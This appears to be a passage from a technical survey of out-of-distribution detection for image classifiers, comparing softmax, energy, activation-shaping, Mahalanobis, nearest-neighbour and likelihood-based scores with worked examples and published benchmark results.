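| Logits | MSP | Average gap (ODIN) | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
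|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4, 3) | 0.9995 | 8.5 | 12 | 12.0 |
| (6, −2, −3) | 0.9995 | 8.5 | 6 | 6.0 |
| (12, 12, 3) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 12 | 12.7 |

The logits (6, −2, −3) are (12, 4, 3) with 6 subtracted from each, so MSP and ODIN's temperature-scaled softmax give both the same score, although their energies differ. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.2 and 7.1.

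A familiar but ambiguous input, such as a photograph of a cat and a dog together, might produce the logits (12, 12, 3). MSP ranks it last and energy ranks it first. The high energy score is reasonable as a measure of familiarity, but the classifier's choice between the two leading classes is still arbitrary. A designer who wants the model to abstain on both unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs therefore needs both scores.

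On a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against six OOD sets, energy had an average FPR95 of 33.0%, compared with 51.0% for MSP and 35.7% for ODIN. Average AUROC rose only from MSP's 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. On textures, for example, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC dropped from 88.5% to 85.2%, so energy must have done worse than MSP at some stricter thresholds. The gain is probably uneven because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, many of which are ambiguous under MSP and score higher under energy. The drop in FPR95 is a poor guide for a designer who intends to accept only the most familiar half of inputs.

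The energy score takes as much computation as the maximum logit. Liu and colleagues found that higher temperatures made detection worse, so the temperature needs no tuning. They also fine-tune networks on extra unfamiliar examples to widen the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Which of the scores that need little computation works best seems to depend on the network. In a comparison of three networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), MSP had the lowest FPR95 on one, energy on another and the maximum logit on the third.

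### Does energy track how common an input is?

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim for energy than good test results. They describe it as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", so that high energy would mean a rare input. Wu and colleagues write out the reasoning. Suppose the joint density of an input and its label is

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal one. Summing over the labels gives $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by negative energy is the same as ranking them by density.

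The algebra is correct, but the first line is an assumption that ordinary training does not enforce. The usual loss for an example with label $y$ is $-z_y(x) + \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$. Adding any function $c(x)$ to all the logits leaves the loss and every probability unchanged, because $c(x)$ cancels between the two terms, but it changes the negative energy by $c(x)$. With $c(x) = 2E(x)$, the ranking by energy is exactly reversed. The loss alone therefore does not determine the energy or tie it to the density.

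In the previous section's one-dimensional example, with class A's training examples near $x = 1$ and class B's near $x = -1$, the logit gap of $3x$ could come from logits of $3x$ and 0 or from logits of $1.5x$ and $-1.5x$.

| Negative energy at | $x=-1$ | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits $3x$ and $0$ | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 30 |
| Logits $1.5x$ and $-1.5x$ | 1.55 | 0.69 | 1.55 | 15 |

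Both versions give identical probabilities everywhere. In the version with logits $3x$ and 0, class B's own training examples look less familiar than the empty region around $x = 0$. The other version gets this right. Both rate $x = 10$, far from any training example, as the most familiar point in the table. Neither corresponds to any density over the whole line, because $e^{-E(x)}$ grows without limit and $Z$ would be infinite. (Pixel values have limits, so images escape this last problem.)

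To explain why energy works, Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of training examples, and they are partly right. Each example pushes the correct class's logit up and the others down by the same total amount. Once the correct class has the highest logit, this raises the negative energy. But the effect comes from how gradient descent reaches a solution, and no corresponding push lowers the negative energy of inputs that the network never sees. Energy is best regarded as a heuristic that often does well.

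### Reshaping the features first

Energy can fail because a few hidden units respond very strongly to an unfamiliar input and inflate the logits. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) reported such spikes in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network. On ID images, the average activation was nearly the same for every unit in the last hidden layer, but on photographs of plants outside ImageNet's classes it varied widely between units, with some far above the rest. Such spikes are compatible with the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues found, since a vector can have a few large entries and still be short overall.

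ReAct, short for "rectified activations", clips the spikes:

1. Run ID images through the network, collect the features, and set a ceiling $c$ at their 90th percentile. For the ResNet-50, $c$ was 1.0.
2. For a new input, compute the features $h_i$ and replace each with $\min(h_i, c)$.
3. Compute the logits from the clipped features, using the network's own last layer.
4. Use the negative energy of these logits as the score.
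5. If the input passes, compute the answer from the original features, so that clipping does not affect accuracy.

Suppose there are four features and the largest logit is four times their sum. A familiar picture with features (0.9, 0.8, 1.1, 0.5) has a logit of 13.2. An unfamiliar one with features (0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.1) has a logit of 13.6, so it looks slightly more familiar. Capping each feature at 1 changes the logits to 12.8 and 5.6, respectively.

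In the ResNet-50, clipping lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%, averaged over four OOD sets. It adds one more pass through the last layer for each input. The improvement depends on the ceiling. FPR95 was 44.6% with the ceiling at the 99th percentile and 74.6% at the 65th, which is worse than without clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using noise images, so they needed no samples from the real OOD sets. Without the fifth step, classification accuracy would have dropped from 75.1% to 73.8%.

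Sun and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation causes the spikes. This layer rescales each unit using its mean and variance on the training data, which are wrong for unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers used the mean and variance of a batch of OOD images instead, the spikes disappeared. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation had similar spikes, and ReAct helped them too, so batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

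Adding the same constant to all of the last layer's weights adds the same multiple of the summed features to every logit. This changes the energy but no probability, which shows how arbitrary the energy is. Sun and colleagues report that adding a positive constant in this way, together with clipping, improved detection.

ASH, short for "activation shaping", starts with the small activations instead of the large ones and removes them. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the lowest 90% of an input's features to zero. Their ASH-S variant then multiplies the remaining features by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ is the sum of the features before pruning and $s_2$ the sum after it. This factor is larger when the activity was spread over many units. If the method keeps the top two of the four features in the example,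 the factor is $e^{3.3/2.0} = 5.2$ for the familiar picture and $e^{3.4/3.2} = 2.9$ for the unfamiliar one. Their logits become 41.7 and 37.0, so the familiar picture again ranks first. ASH needs no statistics from the training data, but the user must still choose how much to prune. Another variant, ASH-B, sets all the remaining features to one shared value and works about as well, so much of the useful information must lie in which units are active and how strong they are in total.

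These are the average FPR95 figures that Djurisic and colleagues reported for two ImageNet networks and the same four OOD sets:

| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| ODIN | 56.5% | 54.2% |
| Energy | 58.4% | 62.4% |
| Energy after ReAct | 31.4% | 45.0% |
| Energy after ASH-B | 22.7% | 35.7% |
| Energy after ASH-S | 22.8% | 38.7% |

The table records how the field saw its progress in 2022, but the ranking has varied in later comparisons. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors across 56 differently trained ResNet-50s and ranked SCALE first, with ASH near the top and MSP low. But Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found that activation shaping was the weakest group on a set of very near OOD images. (SCALE is ASH-S without the pruning, according to the formulas in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution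 Detection* (2026).) Krumpl and colleagues also found that ReAct, ASH and SCALE performed at or near their best on the network trained with the original recipe. Newer recipes change the activation patterns these methods rely on, so a designer should retest the methods whenever the training changes.

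## Scores based on distance from the training examples

An input can produce large logits without resembling any training example. In the one-dimensional example, the point $x = 10$ had the highest negative energy in the table, although the nearest training examples lie around $x = 1$. A distance-based detector would reject this point because it is about nine units from those examples. Distance-based detectors also do not change the trained weights, but unlike most of the scores above, they need access to training data because they compare a new input's features with those of the training examples.

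### The Mahalanobis detector

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, although features usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a detector:

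1. Run the training examples through the network and collect their feature vectors $\phi(x)$.
2. Average the features of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its class, and estimate a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the differences. All classes share it.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean.
5. Use the negative of the smallest distance as the score.

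$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c), \qquad S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x)$$

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is $3^2/4 = 2.25$ for the point (3, 0) and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ for the point (0, 2). The point (0, 2) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is four standard deviations away along a feature that varies little within the class, while (3, 0) is only 1.5 standard deviations away.

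Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking it to softmax. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, then Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of the softmax form, because the term $\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi$ is the same for all classes and cancels. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. But a softmax layer can also separate features with many other distributions, so this is an assumption to check for each network. Distance can add information that the class probabilities lack, because the cancelled term measures how far a feature vector lies from the origin, scaled by the covariance.

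The full method has two more parts. The first nudges the input, as ODIN does, but in the direction that brings its features closer to the nearest class. The second computes distance scores at several layers and takes their weighted sum, using weights that a logistic regression learns from familiar and unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against photographs of house numbers, the distance score alone had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for MSP and 13.5% for ODIN. Adding the nudge lowered it to 7.7%, and adding both parts lowered it to 3.6%.

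As with ODIN, these results depend on tuning with images from the same OOD collection used to test the detector. When Lee and colleagues tuned with adversarially altered ID images instead, FPR95 on the house numbers rose from 3.6% to 24.2%, and from 8.1% to 58.1% for a network trained on CIFAR-100. Later researchers mostly use the last hidden layer alone, without the nudge, which leaves only the threshold to choose.

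### Subtracting the spread that all classes share

The last hidden layer often has hundreds or thousands of features, and many directions in that feature space carry little information about the class. If 768 independent directions each follow a Gaussian, the squared distance of an ordinary ID input averages 768 with a standard deviation of about 39. A near OOD input that departs in only two or three directions and adds 20 to the squared distance would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ID inputs.

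Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021, which subtracts a background term. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, writes it as $d_c(x) - d_0(x)$, where $d_0$ is the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. If we add a second, equally common class to the example, with its mean at (8, 0), the whole dataset has its mean at (4, 0) and variances of 20 and 0.25.

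| Point | Nearest class, $d_c$ | Whole dataset, $d_0$ | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |

The class means differ only in the first feature, so deviations in the second cancel, and (0, 2) gets the same score as the class mean. This helps if the second feature is noise, but it also means the score can't detect an input that is unusual only in that feature.

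The gain from using relative Mahalanobis distance is uneven in practice. Fort fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and tested it with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, a near OOD task. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.0%, the relative version 97.1% and MSP 94.3%. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels badly damaged all three scores, the relative version least. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the two distances on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets. The average FPR95 was 42.5% for the plain version and 41.8% for the relative one.

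### When the length of the features misleads

Individual networks varied widely around these averages. The transformer SwinV2-B labelled 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD collection from which researchers had removed stray ImageNet objects. A less accurate transformer, trained differently, did better, at 31.3%.

Müller and Hein traced the problem to the norm, or length, of the feature vectors. When they drew artificial vectors from the fitted Gaussians, vectors from the same class had almost the same length. SwinV2-B's real features varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors received small distances whether or not they were familiar, and many OOD inputs had short vectors. This is a problem for distance scores because Kang and colleagues found that features tend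 to shrink as inputs become less familiar.

The same variances of 4 and 0.25, with a class mean at (6, 0), reproduce the effect. A strange input with features (4, 3) has a squared distance of 37 from the mean. Shrinking its features to a fifth of their length, (0.8, 0.6), lowers the squared distance to 8.2 without changing their direction. An unusual but genuine member of the class at (6, 1.5) has a squared distance of 9, so it now scores as more unusual than the shrunken input.

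Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring, so the vectors (4, 3) and (0.8, 0.6) become the same point. This lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the average over the 44 networks and five OOD sets from 42.5% to 34.9%. Before the change, the SwinV2-B detector failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images, some of them a single colour. Afterwards it passed all 17. Only three of the 44 networks did not benefit, and two of those came from a training recipe that already produced features of consistent length.

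Discarding length can let extreme inputs through, which these tests would not reveal. When an input grows without limit along a ray, the direction of its feature vector approaches a limit while the vector's length keeps increasing. A detector that uses plain Mahalanobis distance eventually rejects such an input, but one that uses a normalised distance may not. A designer who uses Mahalanobis++ on inputs without a natural upper limit should therefore keep the range check on raw values.

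### Nearest neighbours

One can also drop the Gaussian assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on a network's features and found that those of each class were not normally distributed. Their detector stores the features of every training example, scaled to unit length. It scales a new input's features in the same way and uses the negative of the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector as the score. A small distance means that many training examples lie close by, so the score acts as a rough estimate of density in the feature space.

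With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and $k = 50$, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.2% over five OOD sets, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 38.0% for energy. Mahalanobis distance did much better than nearest neighbours on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, nearest neighbours averaged 54.7%, only slightly better than energy's 58.4% but far better than Mahalanobis distance's 87.4%.

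Normalisation was essential here too, as FPR95 on a contrastively trained ImageNet network was 61 points higher without it. Sun and colleagues found that ID features were longer than OOD ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Müller and Hein deny that ID features are longer in general, but either pattern is a reason to normalise. Some of the early advantage of nearest neighbours over Mahalanobis distance may have come from normalisation, since Mahalanobis++, which also normalises features, had a lower average FPR95 than nearest neighbours in the later comparison of 44 networks (34.9% against 48.9%).

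The training method mattered more than whether the score used the distance to the $k$-th neighbour or the average distance to $k$ neighbours. Supervised contrastive training teaches a network to place examples of the same class close together in feature space. It reduced the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on ImageNet. Also clipping the features with ReAct lowered the ImageNet figure to 26.5%. A designer who cannot retrain the classifier cannot use supervised contrastive training.

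### The part of the features that the logits can miss

Training features usually vary mostly within a subspace of fewer dimensions than the feature vector has. A strange input may have a large component outside this subspace, called the residual, and the last layer may give that component little weight. ViM, short for "virtual-logit matching", adds it to the logits. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe it as the logit of a virtual OOD class, built from the length of the residual:

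$$z_0(x) = \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert, \qquad S(x) = -\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The constant $\alpha$, which is calculated from the training data, puts the residual on the same scale as the ordinary logits. Suppose a familiar picture and a strange one both have logits of (6, 1, 0), so any score based on logits alone is the same for both, and let $\alpha$ be 2. If the residual has length 1 for the familiar picture and 5 for the strange one, the virtual class gets a probability of 2% for the familiar picture and 98% for the strange one.

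Rearranging the formula shows that ViM ranks inputs by their negative energy minus $\alpha \lVert r \rVert$. This is the energy score with a penalty for distance from the subspace, so ViM can have the same weaknesses as energy when the penalty is small. In Kim and Yoon's tests on three ImageNet networks, ViM had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 70.2% for energy and 63.1% for nearest neighbours. But on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 57.5%, worse than MSP's 51.3%.

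### What each score needs

The table gives FPR95 figures from Müller and Hein, each averaged over five OOD sets, and the storage each score would need for 1,000 classes, a million training images and 2,048 features at four bytes per number. The ViT-B is the one whose training recipe already gave well-behaved features.

| Score | Extra storage | 44 networks | SwinV2-B | ViT-B | Contrastive ResNet-50 |
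|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 52.7% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Energy | none | 53.0% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 47.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.2 GB | 48.9% | 40.0% | 54.3% | 47.0% |
| ViM | up to 17 MB | 41.9% | 35.7% | 26.9% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 25 MB | 42.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% | 95.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 42 MB | 41.8% | 36.9% | 30.8% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 25 MB | 34.9% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 44.5% |

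The Mahalanobis scores store one mean per class and a matrix whose size depends on the number of features, so their storage does not grow with the number of training images. Storage for nearest neighbours does grow with every image, but a small sample can be enough. Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.7% with all the ImageNet feature vectors and $k = 1{,}000$, and 54.3% with a random 1% of them (about 80 MB) and $k = 10$. Searching the full set added about 3 milliseconds per image, while searching the sample added no measurable time.

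The Mahalanobis scores require class labels for the training examples, so nearest neighbours and ViM, which don't, are useful when someone has a trained classifier but only unlabelled ID images. With many classes, a shared covariance is more necessary because each class has too few examples to estimate its own, but it is also less plausible that all the classes have the same covariance.

How the network was trained matters more than any of these differences. Plain Mahalanobis distance is the best score in the table for the ViT-B but useless for the contrastive ResNet-50. Mahalanobis++ is the safest default of these scores.

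### When distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs

Late in training, the features of a classifier tend towards neural collapse, in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean and the class means spread out until all are equally far apart. A familiar input is then very close to one mean and far from all the others. Kim and Yoon observed that the distances from an OOD input to the class means usually vary less. Their score, MahaVar, therefore adds a multiple of the variance of these distances to Mahalanobis++.

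Suppose a familiar input has squared distances of 4, 30, 30 and 30 to four class means, and an OOD input has 4, 14, 14 and 14. The smallest distances are equal, but the variances are 126.75 and 18.75. The variance depends only on the component of the feature vector inside the subspace that contains the class means, because any component outside it adds the same amount to every squared distance. If feature vectors have unit length, a larger outside component leaves a smaller inside one. Under perfect collapse, the variance is proportional to the squared length of the inside component, so MahaVar's extra term and ViM's residual measure much the same thing.

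This also means that the method can miss an OOD input whose features lie entirely inside the subspace, because such an input can have as much variance as a familiar one. If the network gives a fox the features of a typical dog, no distance between features can distinguish the fox from a dog.

Adding the variance term modestly lowered average FPR95 on three ImageNet networks, from 47.4% to 44.7%. Variance on its own had an AUROC of only 59.9%. The gains fit the theory, since a thousand class means need at least 999 dimensions to be equally far apart. AUROC rose by 0.3 points on the network with 768 features and by 1.2 points on each of those with 1,024 and 2,048. Kim and Yoon tuned the weight on the variance term using OOD images, but a version without that weight did about as well on the one network for which they report it.

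*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested more broadly whether collapse predicts which detector works best. It compared 22 scores on networks trained on four small image collections. In convolutional networks, where collapse was strong, energy and the maximum logit did best on near OOD inputs, and scores based on class means and decision boundaries became more competitive on inputs further from the training data. In fine-tuned vision transformers, where collapse was much weaker, ViM and other scores based on residuals were among the best. MSP and similar scores were best at catching mistakes on familiar inputs in both kinds of network.

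They then trained a simple model to recommend detectors from eight measurements of collapse, without any OOD data for the new network. When the model moved from one convolutional design to another, the best detector on its shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best available detector. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, though, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. So far, collapse measurements have been a useful guide only within a family of similar networks.

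Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that pulling a new input's features towards the nearest class before scoring them can worsen OOD detection. The pull seems natural if familiar features gather around class means, but it can raise an OOD input's score more than an ID input's. Suppose an ID input scores 0.60 and an OOD input 0.55, where higher scores mean more familiar. If the pull raises them to 0.70 and 0.75, the OOD input wrongly ranks as more familiar. The change in AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs whose order the pull corrects minus the share whose order it spoils, however much it raises the individual scores.

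In their experiments, a pull towards the leading class raised AUROC from 71.8% to 72.9% on held-out ImageNet data. With the same settings, it lowered AUROC by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. None of the 20,205 feature vectors they followed switched to a different leading class, so the pull can lower AUROC even without such switches. The pixel nudge of Lee and colleagues is also a pull towards the nearest class, and it was very successful at detecting house numbers when its strength was tuned on house numbers. Wang and Xiao prove that any fixed adjustment of this kind that reverses the order of even one pair of inputs lowers AUROC for some ID and OOD distributions.

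## Scores based on how probable the input is

Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of features. A more general approach is to estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of the training inputs, whatever its shape, and reject inputs whose density is low. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel inputs as an important source of errors in neural networks and tested a measure of novelty on the problem of monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the rule as accepting an input if its density is above a threshold chosen so that the accepted region contains, say, 95% of the training distribution.

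The reasoning is that a classifier was trained on few examples where the density is low, so its answers there are unreliable. The density model needs no class labels, and it can respond to differences that a classifier ignores, such as those between an aeroplane and a dog. Density is hard to estimate for inputs with thousands of dimensions, but deep generative models seemed to make the rule practical for images.

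### House numbers that look more probable than the training pictures

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the rule with Glow, a kind of generative model known as a flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a vector $z$ of the same size, and training makes $z$ roughly follow a standard Gaussian. The density of the picture is then

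$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the last term accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the picture. Lower figures mean more probable pictures.

| Glow trained on | ID test pictures | OOD pictures |
|---|---|---|
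| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigns a typical picture of a house number a higher probability than a typical CIFAR-10 picture, by a factor with nearly a thousand digits. Yet pictures sampled from the model never look like house numbers.

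Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Reversing the score would not solve it either, because a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to variance. If a model has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected log density for data with the same mean and variance $v$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{v}{2}$. Data with a variance of 0.25 therefore score 0.375 higher on average than the training data, and over 3,072 independent dimensions the difference adds up to 1,152. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in all three colour channels. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, an approximate calculation predicts a higher likelihood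 for house numbers whatever the weights are. Consistent with this explanation, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections, and pictures of a single colour scored highest.

### Correcting for simple pictures

If simple pictures score too high, one repair is to subtract an estimate of how simple each picture is. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) do this in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, using a measure such as the picture's compressed file size. Glow's figures correspond to a total of about 10,640 bits for a CIFAR-10 picture and 7,340 for a house number. Suppose a general-purpose compressor needs 12,000 and 7,500 bits. Glow then uses 1,360 fewer bits than the compressor on the CIFAR-10 picture but only 160 fewer on the house number, so the CIFAR-10 picture ranks as more familiar. *Likelihood-based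 Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that the likelihoods of diffusion models also depend strongly on complexity, and applies a similar correction.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second generative model instead. They treat an input as a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, for example the blank pixels around a shirt and the shirt itself. (In text, common function words might be the background.) The second model trains on copies of the ID data in which random changes, typically to 10–20% of the pixels, have destroyed much of the meaningful structure. The score is

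$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log p(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S),$$

where $p_0$ is the second model's density. The background cancels if both models describe it equally well.

With clothes as ID and digits as OOD, the share of blank pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. Using the likelihood ratio as the score instead of the likelihood raised AUROC from 9.1% to 99.6% on this pair, and from 9.5% to 93.1% with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using other OOD data, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 pictures, so they did not tune on the test sets.

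They also tested a more realistic problem, recognising DNA from unknown bacteria. The ID data came from ten classes discovered before 2011 and the OOD data from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor indicator of whether the species is known. The ratio raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, above an ensemble of 20 classifiers (69.5%) and maximum softmax probability (63.4%), but far below the results on images. Unknown bacteria that were genetically closer to the known ones were harder to detect.

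The ratio helps only if the random changes remove the right information. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained on altered inputs fail on some OOD datasets.

### The densest point is not a typical one

High dimensions offer another explanation for the house numbers. Under a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, a point at distance $r$ from the origin has the log density

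$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The origin is therefore the densest point. But the volume at distance $r$ from it grows as $r^{d-1}$, so the probability of drawing a sample at that distance is proportional to $r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2}$, which peaks near $\sqrt{d}$. With 3,072 dimensions, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the origin. Samples practically never fall near the origin, but its density is about $10^{667}$ times that of a typical sample, so a density threshold would accept it as the most familiar input possible.

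Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low:

1. Average $-\log p(x)$ over the training set, which estimates the entropy of the model.
2. Draw many random batches of $M$ held-out ID pictures, and measure how far each batch's average differs from the training average.
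3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences.
4. Reject a new batch of $M$ inputs if its difference is larger.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, but only about 1% of in-distribution batches. This is useful for detecting that a camera's whole feed has changed, but less so for abstention, because a classifier usually has to accept or decline one picture at a time.

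Larger batches do not always help. Against CIFAR-100, the test rejected only about 20% of batches, even batches of 150 pictures. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 pictures peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces, so no upper or lower threshold on likelihood could separate the two sets.

Whether a point is typical also depends on the quantity one measures. Li and colleagues point out that a Gaussian sample has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$ and an average coordinate close to 0. The origin is typical by its average, though not by its length. A point whose coordinates are all 1 has a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$, but in 3,072 dimensions its average is about 55 standard deviations from 0.

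### Why a perfect density model would not be enough

Better density models might seem to be the answer, but even the exact $p(x)$ leaves out half of the problem. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and these have density $q(x)$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi q(x)}{\pi q(x) + (1-\pi)p(x)}.$$

This probability rises with the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, so the best detector ranks inputs by that ratio. Ranking them by $p(x)$ alone amounts to assuming that $q(x)$ is the same everywhere. (The need for assumptions about unknown data was clear early on: Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, combined a density model with Bayes' rule and prior estimates for known and unknown data.)

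"The same everywhere" depends on how one writes the input down. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes the data, the density at each point is divided by the amount by which $f$ stretches the space there. Suppose the brightness $b$ of the training pictures lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2b$, so that bright pictures are more common. Storing $b^2$ or $b^4$ instead of $b$ loses no information, but it changes the densities:

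| Density when the file stores | $b$ | $b^2$ | $b^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark picture, $b = 0.2$ | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Bright picture, $b = 0.9$ | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The bright picture looks more familiar in the first encoding, the two tie in the second, and the dark one looks more familiar in the third. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the same in all three encodings, because the stretching factor divides both densities and cancels.

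Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, every distribution has an invertible re-encoding that makes it uniform. Every point then has the same density, so density thresholds and typicality tests become useless. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* illustrates this failure in a 2022 experiment with Gaussian data. Designers don't have to choose such an awkward encoding, and the result does not show that density fails in every sensible one. But pixel values are just one possible encoding, and a designer who uses them is making an assumption about which differences matter.

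Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, modelled the density of a classifier's features and found that the classifier tended to make errors where this density was low. These errors included ordinary mistakes on test images, so a density over features may help to predict wrong answers as well as detect unfamiliar inputs.

The level of detail a model captures also affects its scores. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that captures the frequency of each breed will typically give a dog one-hundredth the probability of a cat. This difference is accurate but irrelevant to detecting aeroplanes as out-of-distribution.

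### When a worse density model detects better

In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density model is also a Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean $\mu$ is the only thing to choose. Setting $\mu = 0$ describes the ID data exactly, but detection improves as the mean moves away from the OOD data:

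| Mean of the density model | AUROC if OOD mean is 2 | AUROC if OOD mean is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| Towards $-\infty$ | 92.1% | 7.9% |

The exact model scores $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ as equally unfamiliar. But when the OOD mean is 2, the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is $e^{2x-2}$, which is about 7.4 at $x = 2$ and 0.002 at $x = -2$, so only large positive values suggest an OOD input. A model whose mean is far to the left scores larger inputs as more unfamiliar, which gives the best possible ranking here.

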